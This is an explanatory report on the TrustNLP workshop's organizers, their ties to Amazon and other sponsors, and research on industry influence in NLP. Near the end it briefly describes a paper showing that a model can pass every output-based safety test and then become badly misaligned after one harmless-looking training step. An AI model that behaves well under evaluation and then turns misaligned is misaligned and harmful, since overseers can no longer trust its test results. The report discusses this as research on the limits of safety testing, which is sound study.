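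Gupta and colleagues cite this result to argue that testing a model's outputs misses problems inside it. The result only partly supports their argument, because a lack of correlation shows that the two kinds of metric disagree, but not which one is right.

Organizers have published little in their own workshop. Of the 103 archival papers from the first five editions, only four have a serving organizer as an author. One of these, a 2024 paper on reducing bias by generating better instructions for models, has four serving organizers as authors: Mehrabi, Chang, Galstyan and Gupta.

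### Six of the organizers

**Kai-Wei Chang** is a computer scientist at UCLA and was affiliated with Amazon for five of the six editions. In 2025 he and three colleagues published a workshop paper on how models respond to gender changes in fairy tales.

**Jwala Dhamala** is the only person to have organized every edition as an Amazon employee. She is the first author of BOLD.

**Rahul Gupta** is a senior applied science manager at Amazon and has a doctorate from USC. According to IAPP, he first worked on making Amazon's language-understanding models faster and easier to scale, and he is a co-inventor on more than 25 granted or pending patents. He has also organized a workshop on trustworthy speech processing and a competition on unlearning. On his web page, Gupta gives BOLD as an example of his work on evaluation.

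**Aram Galstyan** works at USC's Information Sciences Institute and has also held positions at Amazon. His 2022 workshop paper with Mehrabi and three others is about using attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs parts of its input, to work out what makes the model's decisions fair or unfair.

**Yang Trista Cao** has organized every edition since 2022, while at Maryland, then UT Austin, then Amazon. She is first author of the 2022 fairness paper and first editor of the 2025 proceedings.

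**Yada Pruksachatkun** organized the first three editions, two of them after leaving Amazon. She is also second author on the fairness paper. She left the committee after 2023 but helped write the retrospective three years later.

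## Employers, sponsors and the question of independence

ACL hosts the workshop and publishes its papers but leaves nearly all the costs to the organizers, so the companies that employ the organizers and sponsor the workshop probably matter more to its budget than ACL does. Amazon has employed more of the organizers and sponsored more editions than any other company.

The proceedings don't record whether the organizers worked on the workshop as part of their jobs or in their spare time. But in a post on its research website, Amazon Science, Amazon credited its Alexa Trustworthy AI team with organizing the 2022 edition, with the aim of "building the community around this important research area". The proceedings list only two of that year's six organizers as Amazon employees.

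### How many organizers had ties to Amazon

The table counts the affiliations in the proceedings and, for 2026, in the call for papers. It separates Amazon employees from academics who also held a post at the company.

| Year | Organizers | Amazon employees | Academics with an Amazon post | All with an Amazon tie | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 5 (71%) | None named |
| 2022 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 (33%) | Not named in the text |
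| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 7 (70%) | Amazon |
| 2024 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 6 (67%) | Amazon |
| 2025 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 6 (50%) | Amazon, Capital One |
| 2026 | 13 | 5 | 2 | 7 (54%) | Amazon, Capital One, Meta |

The figures for 2022 and 2025 are almost certainly too low. Chang and Galstyan listed Alexa AI affiliations in their 2022 fairness paper, and counting them would raise that year's figure to four of six. The 2025 proceedings list no affiliation for Gupta, Krishna or Kumarage. Gupta was at Amazon in 2024 and 2026, so he was very likely there in 2025 too. Krishna and Kumarage were at Amazon by the 2026 call, so the actual figure for 2025 is probably between seven and nine.

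With those corrections, people with Amazon ties made up more than half of every committee.

Amazon's share of the organizing committee has fallen a little since 2023, but universities haven't taken its place. Three of the 2026 organizers had moved from Amazon to Meta or Capital One. Only three of the 13 organizers (Das, Wan and Christodoulopoulos) had no company affiliation in the call.

### Academics with a second post

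According to Columbia Engineering, Amazon created the Visiting Academic position in 2020 as an addition to its older Scholars program. The position was for researchers who did not yet have tenure or had recently received it. They keep their university jobs and work for Amazon part-time, or full-time during a sabbatical.

Amazon Science's *Amazon Visiting Academics* lists three duties for the position: using research to inform Amazon's plans, solving a specific technical problem for a team, and advising junior scientists. The post can also help a researcher's university lab, because Visiting Academics can apply for free cloud-computing credits from Amazon's AWS for research unrelated to their Amazon work.

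Chang fits the description well, since he was an assistant professor and a Visiting Academic in 2021. An undated UCLA DataX profile, *Kai-Wei Chang*, lists him as an associate professor and an Amazon Scholar, a title also open to senior academics.

The 2024 proceedings call Galstyan a Visiting Academic, but the title fits him less well because he was already a research professor and principal scientist at USC's Information Sciences Institute. The organizers may have used it loosely for anyone with a second post.

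It is hard to tell from these labels how close someone is to Amazon. A professor who works there one day a week would have the same title as one who spends a whole year there. The labels also vary between documents. The 2026 call lists both Chang and Galstyan with a university and an Amazon group, but in the retrospective that August, Gupta and colleagues list Chang only at UCLA and Galstyan only at Amazon.

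### Who gave money

The 2021 proceedings have no sponsor page. The workshop was online that year and may not have needed much money. The 2022 volume has a page thanking sponsors, but the text doesn't name them. Amazon is the most likely candidate, since it sponsored every later edition.

The TrustNLP organizers thanked Amazon for its "generous sponsorship" in the 2023 preface and thanked it again in 2024. Capital One joined in 2025 and Meta in 2026. The sponsor pages from 2023 to 2025 have the heading "Gold", which suggests tiered pricing, but the proceedings don't include the prices or what sponsors received in return.

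In the 2026 call from ACL, the organizers promised to use the money to promote "diversity, participation, and mentoring". That could mean paying for students' travel or registration, but they didn't give details. No edition's documents give an amount. The workshop lasts a day or less, so the sum is probably small compared with the salaries of the people who run it.

All three of the 2026 sponsors employed organizers, including Mehrabi and Ramakrishna at Meta and Kumar at Capital One.

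It isn't clear whether companies began sponsoring the workshop before or after its organizers joined them. Capital One may have done so before, since it sponsored the 2025 edition, whose proceedings still listed Kumar at Amazon. But that affiliation could have been out of date, and the bank already had a link to the workshop through Chenyang Zhu, an employee who reviewed papers in 2024. Meta first appears as a sponsor in the same call that first lists Mehrabi and Ramakrishna at the company. The simplest explanation is that organizers changed jobs, stayed on the committee and asked their new employers for money. That would also explain why every 2026 sponsor had someone on the committee.

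### Amazon's partnerships with USC and UCLA

Amazon also pays for research at the two universities that have had someone on every committee.

USC Viterbi, the university's engineering school, announced a joint center with Amazon on 28 January 2021. It opened as the Center for Secure and Trusted Machine Learning and later also used the name USC-Amazon Center on Trustworthy AI. Amazon pays for research projects and doctoral fellowships there, but the announcement gives no amount. A spokesperson told GeekWire that Amazon chose USC partly because the center would give it better access to graduate talent. The company would not say whether it would use the research in its products.

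Xiang Ren, one of the workshop's founders, shared one of the center's first five grants. The grant funded work on federated learning, which trains a model on data from many devices without collecting the data in one place. Another of the five went to Aleksandra Korolova for a project that USC Viterbi lists as "Reconciling Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning". The project's subject is close to the conflict that TrustNLP's founders described in their preface.

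The links continued after Ren left the committee:

- Ren sat on the center's advisory board in 2022–2023, according to the USC-Amazon Center.
- Galstyan gave a keynote at the center's symposium on 30 April 2024 and joined a panel called "Working With Industry". The programme, the USC-Amazon Center's *Annual Symposium* (2024), also included an information session on Amazon's graduate recruiting.
- Three students received fellowships for 2024–2025, as Soetirto (2024), in *USC+Amazon Center Announces 2024-2025 Projects and Fellows*, reported. Ren supervised one of them, Huihan Li. Another, Tejas Srinivasan, shares a name with a TrustNLP reviewer from 2025 and is probably the same person.

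There is no sign that the USC-Amazon Center supported TrustNLP. The outreach menu on its website lists two other workshops, both from 2022. One was FL4NLP, on federated learning for language, where Gupta was a speaker and Alexa AI paid for the paper awards. The center evidently advertised workshops it was involved in, so it would probably have listed TrustNLP if it had supported it. But the menu lists nothing after 2022, so its omission of TrustNLP is weak evidence about later editions.

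UCLA's partnership with Amazon came later. UCLA Samueli, the university's engineering school, announced in *UCLA and Amazon Join Forces to Create Science Hub* (29 October 2021) that Amazon would provide $1 million for the first year, with the option to renew for up to four more years. Fellowships were worth $70,000 a year. The hub was to focus particularly on bias, fairness, accountability and responsible AI, and a joint UCLA-Amazon group would choose the projects.

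Chang supervised two of the first 12 fellows, according to UCLA (2023), but none of the eight awards listed in UCLA Samueli's *UCLA and Amazon Announce 2024 Science Hub Awards* (2025) went to a TrustNLP organizer. The hub was still running in November 2025, when UCLA joined a separate $68 million Amazon program for doctoral students at nine universities. UT Austin, where Das was, is also one of the nine. Each university receives $1.1 million a year for its students, according to UCLA Samueli's *15 UCLA Engineering Doctoral Students Named Amazon AI Fellows* (2025), and most of the rest of the $68 million is cloud-computing credit.

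These announcements don't mention TrustNLP either. Both partnerships began too late to explain its founding, since workshop proposals were due in October 2020, although Amazon and USC were presumably talking by then.

The partnerships also matter because some of the committee's academics worked for Amazon themselves or had students funded by it, so they were not a clear counterweight to the committee's Amazon employees.

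### How common company ties are

Company ties are common in NLP. *The Elephant in the Room* (Abdalla, Wahle et al., 2023) examined 78,187 papers and found that the share with at least one author from the 100 largest listed technology companies rose from 5% in 2017 to 14% in 2022.

They also looked up 681 people who had published at ACL 2022. Of the faculty whose information they could find online, 66% had received industry funding at some point. Of the students, 74% had won a company scholarship or interned at a company. These figures are rough, because people with more industry money may be more or less likely to publish a CV.

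In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) found an industry author on 28% of 58,687 papers. Their figure for 2022 was 36%, much higher than another estimate of 14%, probably because they included every for-profit company they could identify. Workshops had the lowest share of any venue, at 18%, compared with 32% at ACL and 35% at EMNLP.

It is not unusual for a TrustNLP organizer to have company funding, but it is less usual for so many to have ties to the same company. In the sample from ACL 2022, Amazon accounted for only 6% of authors with an industry affiliation, behind Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. It accounts for more than half of all the organizers on TrustNLP's committees. Authors and organizers are different groups, though, and there seems to be no count of who employs the organizers of other workshops.

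### Arguments for and against industry involvement

Bosten and Kleinberg count any company affiliation as a conflict of interest, whether or not it affects the researcher's work. They did not test whether industry papers in NLP reach different conclusions. Their evidence of harm comes from other fields, such as nutrition research, where studies funded entirely by industry were about seven times as likely to reach favorable conclusions as studies with no industry funding.

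This evidence doesn't apply well to TrustNLP. A food company that pays for a study of its product wants a particular answer, but few papers at the workshop seem to test a sponsor's product.

The greater risk is in the choice of subjects, since companies may favor problems whose solutions they can sell over problems that would embarrass them. Bosten and Kleinberg also warn that critical research may stop altogether, and cite the case of Timnit Gebru, who said in December 2020 that Google had fired her over a paper on bias in AI. Abdalla and colleagues describe a related worry, that companies use AI ethics research to weaken or prevent regulation. Amazon sells voice assistants and language models, so it benefits when people trust them, and sponsoring research on trust is good publicity almost regardless of the findings.

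Organizers are also gatekeepers, so they have more influence than ordinary authors. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) examined 295 papers about social media. Editors with recent industry ties handled about a third of the papers whose academic editor was known. About 11% of the papers these editors handled were by their own current or recent co-authors, while the study found no such cases among independent editors. The numbers are small and the field is different, but the editors' role resembles that of workshop organizers.

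There are also good arguments for industry funding. The workshop needs money from somewhere. Abdalla and colleagues cite research linking industry funding to more publications and patents, and they credit companies with drawing attention to practical problems, such as making systems work at scale. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that papers with Big Tech money were cited more than others, but were also more insular and relied more heavily on recent work.

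Company employees can also study things that outsiders can't. The 2023 audit of Twitter's abuse model, for example, used access that outsiders would have struggled to get, and its results were unflattering to the company. Emily Sheng, who co-wrote the audit, had been at Twitter when she reviewed for the workshop a year earlier.

### Signs of influence at TrustNLP

If the organizers were using the workshop to promote their own work, the four papers by serving organizers would be the first place to look:

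| Year | Paper | Organizers among the authors |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | "Attributing Fair Decisions with Attention Interventions" | Galstyan |
| 2024 | "BELIEVE" | Mehrabi, Chang, Galstyan, Gupta |
| 2024 | "Masking Latent Gender Knowledge for Debiasing Image Captioning" | Gupta |
| 2025 | "Will the Prince Get True Love's Kiss?" | Chang |

Four out of 103 archival papers is not many. Two of the four appeared in 2024, when the workshop accepted 91% of submissions, so special treatment would hardly have been necessary. The share of papers by Amazon employees of any kind would be a more useful figure, but the contents pages don't list employers.

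Double-blind review gives some protection, but the organizers who run it can still see who wrote each paper. Organizers also review papers, as Mehrabi and Galstyan both did in 2024, the year their paper "BELIEVE" appeared. They presumably didn't review it, but the proceedings don't show who decided whether to accept it.

It is harder to check whether company ties affect which subjects the workshop covers. Four paper titles from the first five editions name an OpenAI model (ChatGPT, GPT-3 or GPT-4), but none names an Amazon product. This difference may have explanations other than company ties, since ChatGPT was the system researchers most wanted to test and outsiders have little access to Alexa's internals. Papers can also test an Amazon model without naming it in the title.

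TrustNLP's subjects match those of larger conferences, but this doesn't show that Amazon hasn't steered the workshop. Around a third of the papers at ACL and EMNLP have industry authors, so those conferences are not an independent standard. If companies had shifted the whole field's interests, TrustNLP's subjects would still match theirs.

At least one paper with links to two sponsors reached an inconvenient conclusion. In 2026 Yavuz Faruk Bakman and three colleagues proved that testing a model only through its answers cannot guarantee that it will stay safe after an update. A model can pass every test and then become badly misaligned after one harmless-looking training step. The co-authors included Salman Avestimehr, director of the USC-Amazon center, and Duygu Nur Yaldiz, a Capital One fellow according to USC's *Selected Projects 2025-2026*. Companies rely on such tests before they release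 updates, so the result is not good publicity for them. However, a single paper cannot show whether sponsorship kept other critical papers from being written or submitted.

None of these studies of industry influence mentions TrustNLP, and no critic seems to have singled it out. With at most 41 archival papers a year, it may be too small to attract such attention.

### What the organizers have to disclose

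ACL has a conflict-of-interest policy for its conferences, but Bosten and Kleinberg point out that its code of ethics doesn't require authors to declare their conflicts, as many journals do. They suggest adding a statement or checkbox to the submission form. Abdalla and colleagues want a central database of researchers' financial ties to companies. They did not measure conference sponsorship, so their figures would not include Amazon's funding of TrustNLP.

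Nine of the 2026 retrospective's 13 authors worked for companies that sponsored that year's workshop, six at Amazon and three at Meta. One of the two AI models that helped sort the papers was also Amazon's, though this probably did no harm, since a human made the final decisions. A short declaration could disclose these connections.

In their section on limitations, Gupta and colleagues discuss their focus on English and their decision to study a single workshop. They do not mention the sponsors, or that they had nearly all organized the workshop they were assessing. Their employers are listed on the first page, but a reader would have to compare the paper with the call for papers and the proceedings to notice the connection to the workshop.
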